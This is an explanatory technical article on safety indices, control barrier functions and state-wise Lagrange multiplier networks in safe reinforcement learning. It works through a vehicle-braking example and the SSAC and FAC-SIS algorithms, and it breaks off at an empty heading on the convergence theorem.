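# Learning safety indices and barrier-like certificates in reinforcement learning with a multiplier for every state

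## Safety indices, barrier functions and the decrease condition

In reinforcement learning and control theory, a safety index is a function that assigns each state of a system a number measuring how dangerous that state is. The number is zero or less in safe states and rises with danger. If a controller can always keep the number from rising above zero, the system stays safe. The function then works as a safety certificate, because checking a condition on single steps is enough to guarantee safety at all future steps. A control barrier function is the same idea with the sign reversed. For simple machines, engineers derive such functions by hand from the equations of motion. This is very hard for complex machines, so from about 2020 several research groups began to learn the functions, or policies that respect them, from data. Some methods train the policy to satisfy the safety condition.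 Others correct the policy's actions one at a time, or certify the policy on a learned model before it acts.

### Average cost and safety at every state

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a next state s'. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return J(π), where the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. J(π) does not limit the damage the agent may do, so constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which is commonly 1 when the agent does something dangerous and 0 otherwise. In the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost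 C(π) stays within a limit.

Because the expectation averages over starting states, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still crash every time from some of them. Suppose an agent starts in one of ten equally likely states, a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit is 0.1. A policy that always crashes from one state and never from the other nine has an expected cost of 0.1, so it passes. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) adds that such a constraint gives no way to tell which states are safe, and it imposes a separate constraint at each starting state from which safety is possible. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the stricter goal behind this line of work, which is that the agent must stay inside the safe region at every time step.

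When the cost limit is exactly zero, the two formulations are equivalent, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, because costs are never negative and so can total zero only if each one is zero. In practice, though, a cost of 1 arrives only after the dangerous act. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the agent therefore needs many dangerous samples to estimate where danger lies. Yet an agent that had become perfectly safe would receive no more penalties and would lose what it had learned about danger. They used the safety index because it rises before any harm occurs.

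### The decrease condition

The user first writes the safety requirement as a function φ_0, called the original safety index. For collision avoidance, φ_0 = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The safe set contains every state with φ_0 ≤ 0.

The safety index proper, φ, is a second function, which designers usually build out of φ_0. At each step the controller must choose an action whose next state s' satisfies the decrease condition, known in the papers as the safe action constraint:

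φ(s') ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}

Here η is the required drop per step. With η = 0.1, the next value must be 0.4 or lower from a state with φ = 0.5, and zero or lower from φ = 0.05. From φ = −3, the index may rise as long as it does not exceed zero. The condition has little effect deep inside the safe region and binds near the edge and beyond it.

If a controller meets the condition at every step, a system that starts with φ ≤ 0 keeps φ ≤ 0 at every later step. Control theorists call this forward invariance of the set where φ ≤ 0. A system that starts outside this set, with φ = c > 0, returns to it within about c/η steps, which is finite-time convergence. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Control of Quadruped in Varying Dynamics via Safety Index Adaptation*, want finite-time convergence because discretisation errors and hardware noise can push a real robot out of the set even under a sound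 control law.

All of this assumes that some action meets the condition. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls a safety index valid when at least one such action always exists. Papers differ on which states "always" covers. Yun and colleagues' general definition covers only states where φ is zero or above, but for the robot in their experiments they required that some action could lower φ whatever its value. Ma and colleagues, in the zero-violation paper, assume that a suitable action exists at every possible starting state. A valid index guarantees only that a suitable action exists, so a policy can still be unsafe if it picks a different one.

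Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, found that the same kind of function is called a potential function, safety index or barrier function, depending on the method. A control barrier function h is the negative of the safety index, h = −φ. It is at least zero on the safe set, and some allowed action always stops it falling too fast. Unlike the decrease condition, the usual barrier condition also limits how quickly a system may approach the boundary from the safe side. Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use h differently, for a constraint function that is positive in unsafe states.

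### Why speed must enter the index

For most machines, φ_0 cannot itself serve as the safety index φ. Suppose the safety rule concerns position and the control is a force, as with almost any vehicle. The force changes the acceleration at once, but it changes the speed only over time and the position later still. When φ_0 reaches zero, the rate at which the distance is shrinking depends on the vehicle's current speed, which no action can change instantly. In control theory, the relative degree of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it with respect to time before the control input appears. For a position rule with force inputs the relative degree is two, but a safety index needs a relative degree of one.

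A safe set defined only by position contains inevitably unsafe states, which do not yet violate the constraint but from which no allowed action can prevent a later violation. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car following another under a constraint that looks one step ahead. The car can be going far too fast and still satisfy the constraint, because the cars will not touch within one step. Since its braking is limited, it later reaches a state where every action leads to a collision at the next step. A usable index must be positive in inevitably unsafe states, even though φ_0 is still negative there.

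Adding the rate of change of φ_0 achieves this:

φ = φ_0 + k·(rate of change of φ_0), with k > 0

If ḋ is the rate at which the distance d grows, then φ_0 = d_min − d changes at the rate −ḋ, which is the closing speed. Acceleration directly changes the closing speed, so the new index has relative degree one. The agent must be able to observe the closing speed or work it out from its sensors.

Liu and Tomizuka gave the general recipe in 2014, and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) sets out its conditions. The designer adds derivatives of φ_0 up to some order m, with weights k_1 to k_m, until the highest derivative has a relative degree of one. The weights must make every root of 1 + k_1·s + … + k_m·s^m a negative real number (here s is the polynomial's variable), which keeps the system from overshooting the original boundary.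 Liu and Tomizuka showed that when the control force is unlimited, there is always an action that stops φ from rising at the boundary. Real brakes have limited force, so whether the index is valid depends on the weights.

The new index can be negative where φ_0 is positive. With d_min = 1 m and k = 1, a vehicle that is half a metre from an obstacle and backing away at 2 m/s has φ = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, even though it is too close. The forward-invariance result therefore covers the states where both φ ≤ 0 and φ_0 ≤ 0. To leave that set by coming too close, a vehicle would have to be still approaching the obstacle when d = d_min. At that point φ would equal k times the closing speed, which is positive, and the decrease condition prevents φ from becoming positive.

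Several of the papers on collision avoidance use a more flexible version:

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ

The parameter k sets how heavily closing speed is weighted relative to distance. The parameter σ is a safety margin, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.12 in a braking experiment to absorb small violations caused by numerical error. The exponent n sets the shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the plane of distance and speed. The boundary is a straight line for n = 1 and a parabola for n = 2, and for n = 0.5 the permitted speed grows with the square root of the distance. With σ = 0 and n = 1, the formula reduces to φ_0 plus k times its rate of change.

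### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight towards a fixed obstacle and must stay at least 1 m away. Its top speed is 5 m/s and its hardest braking is 5 m/s², the same limit that Ma and colleagues use in their braking illustration in *Feasible Actor-Critic*. At a distance of d = 2 m and a speed of 5 m/s, φ_0 = 1 − 2 = −1, so the state belongs to the safe set. But the state is inevitably unsafe, because stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, which is 2.5 m at 5 m/s. Even with the brakes fully on, the vehicle passes the 1 m mark at about 3.9 m/s and hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s.

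With the index φ = 1 − d + k·v and k = 1, the same state has φ = 1 − 2 + 5 = 4, far above zero. Whether the index is valid depends on its rate of change under full braking. The shrinking distance raises φ by v per second and the falling speed lowers it by 5k per second, so the net rate is v − 5k. Braking can therefore stop φ rising only if k ≥ v/5. For this to hold at every speed up to 5 m/s, k must be at least 1. With k = 0.5, braking suffices only up to 2.5 m/s.

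| Speed | Stopping distance | Change in φ per second at full braking, k = 0.5 | Same, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.1 m | −1.5 | −4 |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.625 m | 0 | −2.5 |
| 4 m/s | 1.6 m | +1.5 | −1 |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | +2.5 | 0 |

The harm from setting k too small varies. With k = 0.5 and a speed of 5 m/s, φ reaches zero at 3.5 m, the shortest distance at which full braking still keeps the vehicle 1 m from the obstacle. But φ rises during braking, and by the time the speed has dropped to 4 m/s, the distance is 2.6 m and φ = 0.4. The index is therefore invalid and does not guarantee safety, even though the vehicle stops safely in this case. With k = 0.4, φ is still zero at 3 m and 5 m/s, although the vehicle needs 3.5 m, so the index classes an inevitably unsafe state as safe.

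A large k also makes the vehicle brake earlier than necessary. With k = 1, a vehicle at 5 m/s must begin to brake 6 m from the obstacle, although it could wait until 3.5 m and still stop in time. An index that is quadratic in speed can avoid this. The function φ = 1 − d + v²/10 is zero exactly on the stopping curve, and full braking holds it constant at every speed. Yang and colleagues tested a function of this type, −d + k·v², on a vehicle with a minimum distance of zero and braking of up to 10 m/s². With k = 0.05, it gave the largest region from which the vehicle can avoid a crash. With k = 0.5, the region was smaller and the vehicle slowed down earlier than it had to. They obtained the same largest region from the form with σ, n and k by setting n = 0.5 and k = 0.23. Calculating either setting requires knowing how hard the vehicle can brake.

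For a robot that moves in a plane and can also steer, Zhao and colleagues derive a general design rule:

n·(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max

Here v_max is the top relative speed and a_min is the hardest braking, written as a negative number. In the proof, the state in which it is hardest to stop φ rising is the one where the robot heads straight for the obstacle at top speed. Turning does not change the closing speed at that instant, so only braking helps. For n = 1 the exponent is zero and the rule becomes k ≥ v_max/|a_min|, which gives the k ≥ 1 of the braking example. For n = 2 and σ = 0, the same vehicle would need k of about 20.2, and at 5 m/s φ would reach zero about 10 m from the obstacle. The choice of n therefore strongly affects how cautious a valid index is.

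The rule requires no equations of motion, but it does require a time step close to zero and known bounds on speed and acceleration. The robot must also be able to produce any combination of braking and turning within its bounds, and no more than one obstacle may be critical at a time.

A change in the machine can also invalidate a safety index. If a heavy load halved the braking deceleration in the example to 2.5 m/s², k = 1 would work only at speeds up to 2.5 m/s, and the rule would require k ≥ 2. For a four-legged robot that carried packages of up to 5.9 kg, Yun and colleagues used the index φ = d_min² − d² − 2k·d·ḋ, with d_min = 1 m, and adjusted k whenever the payload changed.

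### Multipliers, and why each state needs its own

The commonest way to impose a constraint on a learning algorithm is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of violation. For a limit on average cost, the algorithm looks for the policy that minimises

L(π, λ) = −J(π) + λ·(C(π) − limit), with λ ≥ 0

while a second update adjusts the price. If the cost is over the limit, λ goes up and the next policy is more cautious. If the cost is under the limit, λ comes down and reward counts for more. When the process settles, one of two things is true at the solution: the constraint has slack and λ is zero, or the policy sits exactly at the limit and λ may be positive. Mathematicians call this complementary slackness.

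A single multiplier is enough for a single constraint, but the decrease condition is a separate constraint at every state, and the right multiplier differs between states. In the braking example, suppose that braking at a rate b carries a penalty of b², as in the task of Yang and colleagues, and consider only the present instant. With k = 1, a vehicle at φ = 0 must brake at b ≥ v or φ will rise. Minimising b² + λ·(v − b) gives b = λ/2, so the multiplier that produces just enough braking is λ = 2v. This is 10 at a speed of 5 m/s and 2 at 1 m/s, and it is 0 wherever φ is below zero and the vehicle need not brake. A uniform multiplier of 2 would yield braking of 1 m/s² everywhere, which is unnecessary on an open road and much too weak at 5 m/s near the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues describe the same outcome for single multipliers in general, with a policy that is overcautious in safe regions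 and remains unsafe in hazardous ones.

Distance and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and no algorithm can store a separate multiplier for each. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma and colleagues replaced the list of multipliers with a function λ(s), a neural network that takes a state as input and returns its multiplier. Training adjusts this network's weights alongside the policy's. Because the network generalises, a multiplier learned at 4.9 m/s carries over to 5 m/s without a new sample. The drawback, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that high multipliers can also spread to safe states next to a hazard.

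If no action can satisfy the constraint at a state s, the violation persists and every update raises the multiplier λ(s). Ma and colleagues prove that λ(s) then grows without bound, and they use the trained multiplier network to classify states. A multiplier of zero indicates a state well inside the region where safety is achievable, a finite positive one indicates a state on the region's boundary, and one above a hand-set threshold indicates a state that cannot be made safe. Their constraint was on expected cost. When the constraint is the decrease condition, a multiplier may grow without bound either because the state is inevitably unsafe or because the index is badly chosen. An example of a badly chosen index is k = 0.5 at 3.5 m and 5 m/s, where the vehicle can still stop in time but no amount of braking keeps φ from rising.

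## Enforcing a fixed safety index through a multiplier network

The reason to train the decrease condition into the policy is that it gives the learner an early warning. Suppose the vehicle from the braking example is 6 m from the obstacle at 5 m/s, and an untrained policy does not brake. A cost signal stays at 0 for one second and turns to 1 only when the vehicle crosses the 1 m limit. That is half a second after the vehicle passed the last point, 3.5 m from the obstacle, where full braking could still have stopped it in time. The index φ = 1 − d + v starts at zero. If the policy acts every tenth of a second, φ rises to 0.5 in the first step, so the learner can detect the mistake from a single harmless transition.

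A learner with only the cost signal must work backwards from a violation to actions it took up to ten steps earlier. It also loses this evidence as the policy improves, because old harmful runs drop out of the replay buffer, the store of past transitions it learns from. With the safety index, it can learn how hard the vehicle has to brake from transitions that cause no harm. From the same starting point, braking at 4.8 m/s² keeps φ just below zero, while braking at 4 m/s² raises it to 0.08. However, the learner now relies on the designer's formula to identify danger, so the policy's safety is limited by how accurate that formula is.

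*Feasible Actor-Critic* still relied on harm despite its multiplier network, because it used cost signals. In its experiments on Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark in which a robot reaches goals while avoiding hazards, the constraint allowed dangerous actions in up to 10% of steps. Ma and colleagues also gave a second reason for training safety into the policy. Methods that correct each action need a model of the system in advance, and they can't easily guarantee that the corrected policy is still the best one available.

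### A precursor that used a vehicle model

An early attempt to train a barrier condition into a driving policy came from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*. They applied the condition directly to the original safety index:

φ_0(s_{t+m}) ≤ (1 − α)^m · φ_0(s_t)

Here m is the relative degree and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the car may approach the limit. With the paper's settings of α = 0.3 and m = 3, the factor is 0.34, so a car may use about two-thirds of its remaining margin in three steps. If the car is already too close, the violation must shrink by the same proportion.

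Looking m steps ahead serves the same purpose as the closing-speed term in a safety index. Steering and acceleration do not affect position until m steps later, and Ma and colleagues prove that with a shorter look-ahead the constraint has zero gradient with respect to the policy, so training could not improve how well the policy satisfies it. Their algorithm simulates the m steps with a model of the vehicle and differentiates the result. It then looks for the best small change to the policy that satisfies a linear approximation of the constraints, and takes a recovery step if there is none. The multipliers in this calculation do not vary with the state.

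They tested it on a simulated six-lane intersection, training for 2 million steps with up to eight surrounding vehicles in view. The violation score was the total amount by which squared distances fell short of the required minimum.

| Method | Average violation per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, α adjusted during training | 0.169 | −1.052 |
| Barrier condition, α fixed | 0.374 | −0.769 |
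| Model-based, limit imposed at each of ten predicted steps | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| Model-free, limit on accumulated cost | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The paper's headline figure, a 74% reduction in violations, compares the best version with the model-free method. The same version had 66% fewer violations than the other model-based method, and the version with fixed α had 24% fewer. The safest version also had the lowest return. The two barrier versions learned 3.36 times faster than the ten-step method, which is close to the ten-to-three ratio of predicted steps.

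When violations exceed a tolerance, the algorithm raises α, even though this loosens the constraint, because a very strict constraint often leaves no acceptable policy change and forces recovery steps. Violations never reached zero in these tests, which Ma and colleagues attributed to the approximate solver. They also ran the policy on a real car, with virtual traffic for safety.

### From one constraint per state to an expectation

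Later in 2021, Ma and colleagues stopped using a vehicle model. Their zero-violation paper introduced the safe set actor-critic (SSAC), which combines a fixed safety index with the multiplier network. This change was in line with a decisive shift in the field from model-based to model-free methods since 2017, which Kushwaha and Biron (2026) report in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*.

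To shorten the formulas, write g for the amount by which an action misses the decrease condition:

g(s, a) = φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}

A positive g is a violation and a negative g is slack. SSAC looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those with g(s, π(s)) ≤ 0 at every possible state s. With one multiplier per constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = −E[v(s)] + Σ_s λ(s)·g(s, π(s))

where v(s) is the expected return from state s and the expectation runs over states drawn with probability p(s). An algorithm cannot compute the sum, because there are infinitely many states and it sees only samples. SSAC therefore moves the constraint term inside the expectation:

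L'(π, λ) = E[−v(s) + λ(s)·(φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0})]

The algorithm can estimate this by averaging over a batch of sampled states, and a proof in *Feasible Actor-Critic* justifies doing so. The constraint part of L' is Σ_s p(s)·λ(s)·g(s, π(s)), which is the Lagrangian term for the rescaled constraint p(s)·g(s, π(s)) ≤ 0. Wherever p(s) is positive, dividing by it gives back the original constraint. The two problems are therefore equivalent if p(s) is positive at every constrained state and zero everywhere else.

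Both halves of that condition matter. If a constrained state has p(s) = 0, its constraint disappears from L', and if an inevitably unsafe state has positive probability, L' contains a constraint that no policy can satisfy. In training, the states come from the replay buffer, so p(s) depends on which states recent policies visited. For a dangerous state that the agent has never visited, the only protection comes from what the networks generalise from nearby states.

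The expectation also makes the multipliers easier to learn. In the braking example, the right multiplier at the boundary was λ = 2v, or 10 at 5 m/s. That value is right in L' no matter how rare the state is, because p(s) scales both the reward term and the constraint term. With the sum, the same state would need a multiplier of 0.1 if it made up 1% of the samples, so the network would have to learn how common each state is as well as how dangerous it is.

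### A critic for one step of the index

Like other actor-critic methods, SSAC trains the policy (the actor) with the help of critics, networks that estimate the consequences of an action. A standard critic Q(s, a) learns from the target

r + γ·Q(s', a')

where r is the reward just received and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. SSAC adds a second critic, Q_c(s, a), for the safety index. Its signal is g in place of the reward, and its discount is zero. The second term of the target drops out and leaves an ordinary regression problem with the loss

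½·(Q_c(s, a) − [φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}])²

Training the critic Q_c needs no dynamics model, because each transition in the buffer already contains the next state s', from which φ(s') can be computed. Improving the policy also requires the derivative of φ(s') with respect to the action. SSAC gets it by differentiating Q_c, whereas its precursor used a vehicle model.

Another advantage of a zero discount is that the one-step value g depends only on the current state and action, so transitions recorded under an old, unsafe policy remain correct training data. The correct values for a critic of total future cost change each time the policy changes, because they depend on what the policy will do later. With a zero discount, the critic also never has to learn from its own estimates of later states, which is a common source of error in reinforcement learning.

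Q_c contains no information beyond the first step, so long-run safety depends entirely on whether the index is valid. *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023) learns its certificate, and it replaces the one-step condition with a multi-step version to balance bias against variance.

The 2021 version of the SSAC paper has a misprint that could mislead anyone implementing the method. Equation 11 has φ(s) where the critic's loss has φ(s'). With η = 0, the printed expression is φ(s) − max{φ(s), 0}, which is never positive and does not depend on the action, so a critic trained on it would never register a violation. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Safe Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

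### The training loop, with two updates worked through

SSAC alternates between acting and learning. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each transition in the buffer. At every learning step the algorithm updates the critics on a batch from the buffer. At every third step it also updates the policy, by lowering the average of

w·log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s)·Q_c(s, a)

The first term keeps the policy somewhat random so that it continues to explore, and w sets its weight. The second rewards return, and the third charges the local price for breaking the decrease condition. At every twelfth step the algorithm updates the multiplier network's weights ξ by gradient ascent:

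ξ ← ξ + β·Q_c(s, a)·∇λ(s)

Here β is the learning rate and ∇λ(s) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The update raises the multiplier at s when Q_c is positive and lowers it when Q_c is negative. The algorithm updates the policy four times for each multiplier update, which gives the policy time to respond to the current multipliers before they change.

The braking example shows both directions. Suppose the vehicle travels at 5 m/s, with k = 1, η = 0 and a time step of 0.1 s, and braking at rate b costs 0.1·b² per step. Over one step, φ changes by 0.5 − 0.105·b. Each state has its own multiplier, which is 4 both at 6 m from the obstacle and at 10 m, and the step size is 1. Over the current step alone, the policy minimises 0.1·b² + 4·g, which gives b = 2.1 m/s² at both distances.

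| | 6 m away (violated) | 10 m away (satisfied) |
|---|---|---|
| φ before the step | 0 | −4 |
| φ after braking at 2.1 m/s² | 0.28 | −3.72 |
| g | 0.28 | −3.72 |
| Multiplier after the update | 4.28 | 0.28 |
| Braking after the next policy update | 2.25 m/s² | 0.15 m/s² |

At 6 m the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches about 9.1. The vehicle then brakes at about 4.8 m/s², which holds φ at zero, and g becomes zero. At 10 m the next update would make the multiplier negative, so it stops at zero and the vehicle no longer brakes.

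The downward change is 13 times the upward one, because slack deep in the safe region can be far larger than a typical violation near its edge. This does no harm when each state has its own multiplier, but in a network the two states share weights, so lowering the multiplier on the open road can also lower it near the obstacle.

### Why the multipliers oscillate

The output of a multiplier network must also stay nonnegative. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit that includes a version of feasible actor-critic for autonomous driving, passes the output through the Softplus function, log(1 + e^x). The result is always positive, so a multiplier can approach zero but never reach it.

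The multiplier learns more slowly where this function is flatter. In a network with a single weight x, the function's slope is about ten times smaller when the multiplier is 0.1 than when it is 4. The smaller slope shrinks both the update to x and the effect of that update on the multiplier, so a violation of a given size changes the multiplier about a hundred times less. A state that was safe under an earlier policy but has become dangerous under a new one would therefore be penalized late. This is a simple case of a general problem that Zhang and colleagues identify: gradient ascent on a network's weights does not change the multipliers by the amounts that the theory prescribes.

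They attribute the oscillation in training first to delay. The multiplier lags behind the policy, so the penalty is too weak during violations and too strong after they stop. This makes the policy swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. Using a network for the multiplier makes the swings worse. As training moves on to other states, the network can also forget the penalties for states that are still hazardous.

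In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, besides using the delayed updates, Ma and colleagues had held off training the multiplier network until the estimated cost came close to its limit. This made training much more stable, but they still listed oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier's updates as open problems.

Zhang and colleagues propose two changes. The first adds a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)·g², to the policy's loss when the constraint is violated. In the 6 m example with ρ = 10, the vehicle's braking would rise from 2.1 to 3.05 m/s² before the multiplier changes. The second replaces gradient ascent on the multiplier network with regression. The algorithm computes the multiplier's target value, max{λ + ρ·g, 0}, which is 5.8 in the example, and trains the network to output it. If violations across all states remain too large, the algorithm increases ρ, up to a fixed cap.

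They constrain the total future cost from each state, so they have not tested the remedy on a safety index. They prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training settles on is optimal. Both results assume that the return is concave in the policy, that the constraint is convex in the policy, and that the network can represent its targets exactly. They concede that convexity is hard to establish with a separate constraint at every state.

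### What SSAC assumes

SSAC's own convergence proof assumes, among other things, that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If a slippery road instead sends φ from 0 to either 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, regression makes Q_c equal to the average, zero. The action then appears to satisfy the condition, although it violates the condition half the time.

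The agent's observations must also include the distance to each obstacle and how fast that distance is changing. Without the rate of change, a vehicle 6 m away and closing at 5 m/s looks the same as one 6 m away and closing at 1 m/s. The network would have to give both the same multiplier, which would be too low for the first or too high for the second.

SSAC also assumes that the safety index is valid. Ma and colleagues chose φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ with n = 2, k = 1 and σ = 0.04, based on a design rule from Zhao, He and Liu (2022), *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*. The same values would fail on the vehicle in the braking example. At 5 m/s and φ = 0, it would need to brake at about 24.6 m/s² to stop φ rising, nearly five times what its brakes can do. SSAC cannot correct such an index, so the policy would become more and more cautious at the affected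 states without ever meeting the condition.

Finally, the multiplier must change more slowly than the policy, because the proof treats the policy as fully adapted to the current multipliers before they change again. Equation 16 of the 2021 version reverses the order of the learning rates, which would make the multiplier change faster than the policy and contradicts the surrounding text. The experiments do not quite follow the text either, because the multiplier's learning rate was higher than the policy's and only the longer interval between its updates slowed it down.

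### What is lost when η is zero

In the SSAC experiments the required rate of decrease, η, was zero. The decrease condition then becomes

φ(s') ≤ max{φ(s), 0}

The set φ ≤ 0 remains forward invariant, but a system that starts outside it no longer has to return. The bound of c/η steps for returning from φ = c becomes infinite, so the method loses the finite-time convergence that Zhao and colleagues prove for their implicit safe set algorithm.

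Suppose the vehicle in the braking example, with k = 1, is 5.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 5 m/s, so φ = 0.5. With η = 0, the condition allows it to hold φ at 0.5 indefinitely by slowing as it approaches. It would then cross the 1 m limit after about 2.3 seconds and come to rest half a metre from the obstacle, despite meeting the condition at every step. With η = 0.02, it would have to brake slightly harder. After 25 steps, φ would be back at zero with the vehicle still 1.23 m away, and from there the condition would keep it outside the limit.

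Setting η to zero makes a valid index easier to find, because it requires only an action that keeps φ from rising. With k = 1, full braking at the top speed of 5 m/s lowers φ by only 0.025 per step, so any η above 0.025 would make the index invalid at that speed.

The loss matters most while the agent is still learning, because an untrained policy often leaves the safe set. Small errors can also build up. If a mistake in Q_c lets φ rise from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 becomes the new ceiling, and the next mistake can raise it again. The margin σ absorbs a little of this. With d_min = 1 m and σ = 0.04, the boundary for a stationary vehicle is about 2 cm outside the limit. If φ rises above 0.04, a stationary vehicle can be too close to the obstacle without the constraint pushing it to back away.

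## Learning the safety index and the policy together

SSAC cannot repair a bad safety index, and a designer who does not know how a machine moves may be unable to find a good one. Learning the index from data is circular, because judging an index requires a policy that already brakes well enough, and training such a policy requires a valid index. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example is moving at 5 m/s, with φ above zero and rising by 2.5 per second. The rate of change is v − k·b, where b is the braking rate. If k = 0.5 and the brakes are fully on, the index is at fault. If k = 1 and the vehicle is braking at only 2.5 m/s², the policy is at fault. Someone who does not know how hard the vehicle can brake cannot tell whether to correct the index or the policy.

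Ma and colleagues, in the joint synthesis paper, found that some earlier methods avoided this problem by learning a certificate with the help of a dynamics model or a known controller, while others trained a policy under a certificate assumed to be valid. Their own algorithm, FAC-SIS (feasible actor-critic with safety index synthesis), learns the certificate and the policy in the same training run, and they describe it as the first to need neither a known controller nor a valid certificate. It still needs the general form of the index, φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ, and sensors that reveal distance and closing speed. Within the index, it learns only the parameters σ, n and k, written together as ζ.

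### A loss for the index

Training the index requires a number that says how far it is from being valid. As before, g(s, a) is the amount by which an action misses the decrease condition. The loss is

J(φ) = E[ max{g(s, π*(s)), 0} ]

where π* is the best policy that meets the condition. If the index is valid, π* never violates the condition and J(φ) = 0. If J(φ) is positive, even π* lets φ rise too much at some sampled states.

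Taking only the positive part of g matters. Suppose four equally common states have φ above zero and speeds of 1, 2.5, 4 and 5 m/s, and π* brakes fully in all of them. With g measured per second and η = 0, the results are as follows.

| k | g at the four speeds | Plain average of g | J(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5, 0, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | −2.5, −1, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −4, −2.5, −1, 0 | −1.875 | 0 |

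With k = 0.7, the index fails at two of the four speeds, but the plain average is still negative because slack at low speeds cancels out the violations at high speeds. J(φ) reaches zero only when the index works at all four speeds.

The definition does not cover invalid indices, because no policy then meets the condition everywhere and there is no "best policy that meets the condition". The workshop slides *Joint Synthesis of Safe Control Policies and Safety Certificates* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoid this problem by defining J(φ) as the smallest expected violation that any policy can achieve. This definition does not depend on reward.

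### Combining the two losses

The index now has a loss, J(φ), and the policy and multipliers have another, the Lagrangian L' from SSAC. Ma and colleagues object that earlier methods with two such losses took a weighted sum of them or alternated between them, with little theory to justify either. They try to show that L' can be used to train the index as well as the policy and multipliers.

Their argument starts from complementary slackness, which here applies to each state separately. Let λ* be the optimal multiplier. If at least one action meets the decrease condition at s, then

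λ*(s)·g(s, π*(s)) = 0

If no action at state s meets the condition, λ*(s) grows without bound, as in *Feasible Actor-Critic*. The algorithm therefore clips every multiplier at a ceiling λ_max, which must be higher than the optimal multiplier at every state where the condition can be met. A multiplier equal to λ_max then indicates a state where the index fails.

The next step is to put π* and λ* into the Lagrangian:

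L'(π*, λ*, φ) = E[−v(s)] + E[λ*(s)·g(s, π*(s))]

States where the condition can be met add nothing to the second term, by complementary slackness. At every other state the multiplier is λ_max and g is positive, so the second term equals λ_max times the expected violation. This gives the paper's central lemma:

L'(π*, λ*, φ) = λ_max·J(φ) + Δ, where Δ = E[−v(s)] under π*

In the four-speed example with k = 0.5 and λ_max = 20, the first part would be 20. The proof treats Δ as a constant that does not depend on φ. If that were right, the index that minimises L' would also minimise J(φ), and the whole task would become one nested problem:

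min over φ, max over λ, min over π, of L'(π, λ, φ)

The two inner steps are those of SSAC, and the outer step changes the index to reduce the violations that remain.

### Updating the index

For the outer step, FAC-SIS uses the gradient of L' with respect to the index parameters, with the policy and multipliers held fixed:

G = λ(s)·∇g(s, π(s)), followed by ζ ← ζ − β·G

Here ∇ means the derivative with respect to σ, n and k. It is easy to compute because φ is an explicit formula that the algorithm can evaluate at both s and s'. States with large multipliers have the most influence on the index, and states with a multiplier of zero have none.

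The direction of the update depends on whether the vehicle starts the step inside or outside the set φ ≤ 0. Ma and colleagues work out both cases for η = 0. In the braking example, with n = 1 and a time step of 0.1 s, full braking reduces the speed from 5 to 4.5 m/s. The derivatives are then:

| Start of the step | g | Derivative with respect to k | Derivative with respect to σ |
|---|---|---|---|
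| φ(s) > 0 | φ(s') − φ(s) | −0.5 (the change in speed) | 0 |
| φ(s) ≤ 0 | φ(s') | 4.5 (the new speed) | 1 |

A violation at a state outside the set pushes k up, because braking lowers φ faster when speed has more weight. A violation at a state inside the set pushes k and σ down, because a smaller φ(s') is more likely to stay below zero. When the multipliers are equal, the downward push on k is nine times as strong as the upward push, so the value at which k settles depends heavily on which states the agent visits.

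The rest of the algorithm resembles SSAC. FAC-SIS updates the policy and the multiplier network at the same intervals as SSAC and updates the index every 24 learning steps, so there are eight policy updates and two multiplier updates for each index update. At each update, the algorithm scales any gradient longer than 1 down to length 1, which keeps a large multiplier from moving the index far in one step.

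Learning the index makes replay buffer data harder to use. In SSAC, a stored transition gives a correct value of g whichever policy chose the action. FAC-SIS must recompute g whenever the index changes, and the critic Q_c then takes time to fit the new values. The index gradient should also reflect the current policy, but without a dynamics model, the next state s' is known only for actions the agent took. If an early policy braked at half strength, its transitions can make a valid index look invalid.

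### The convergence theorem

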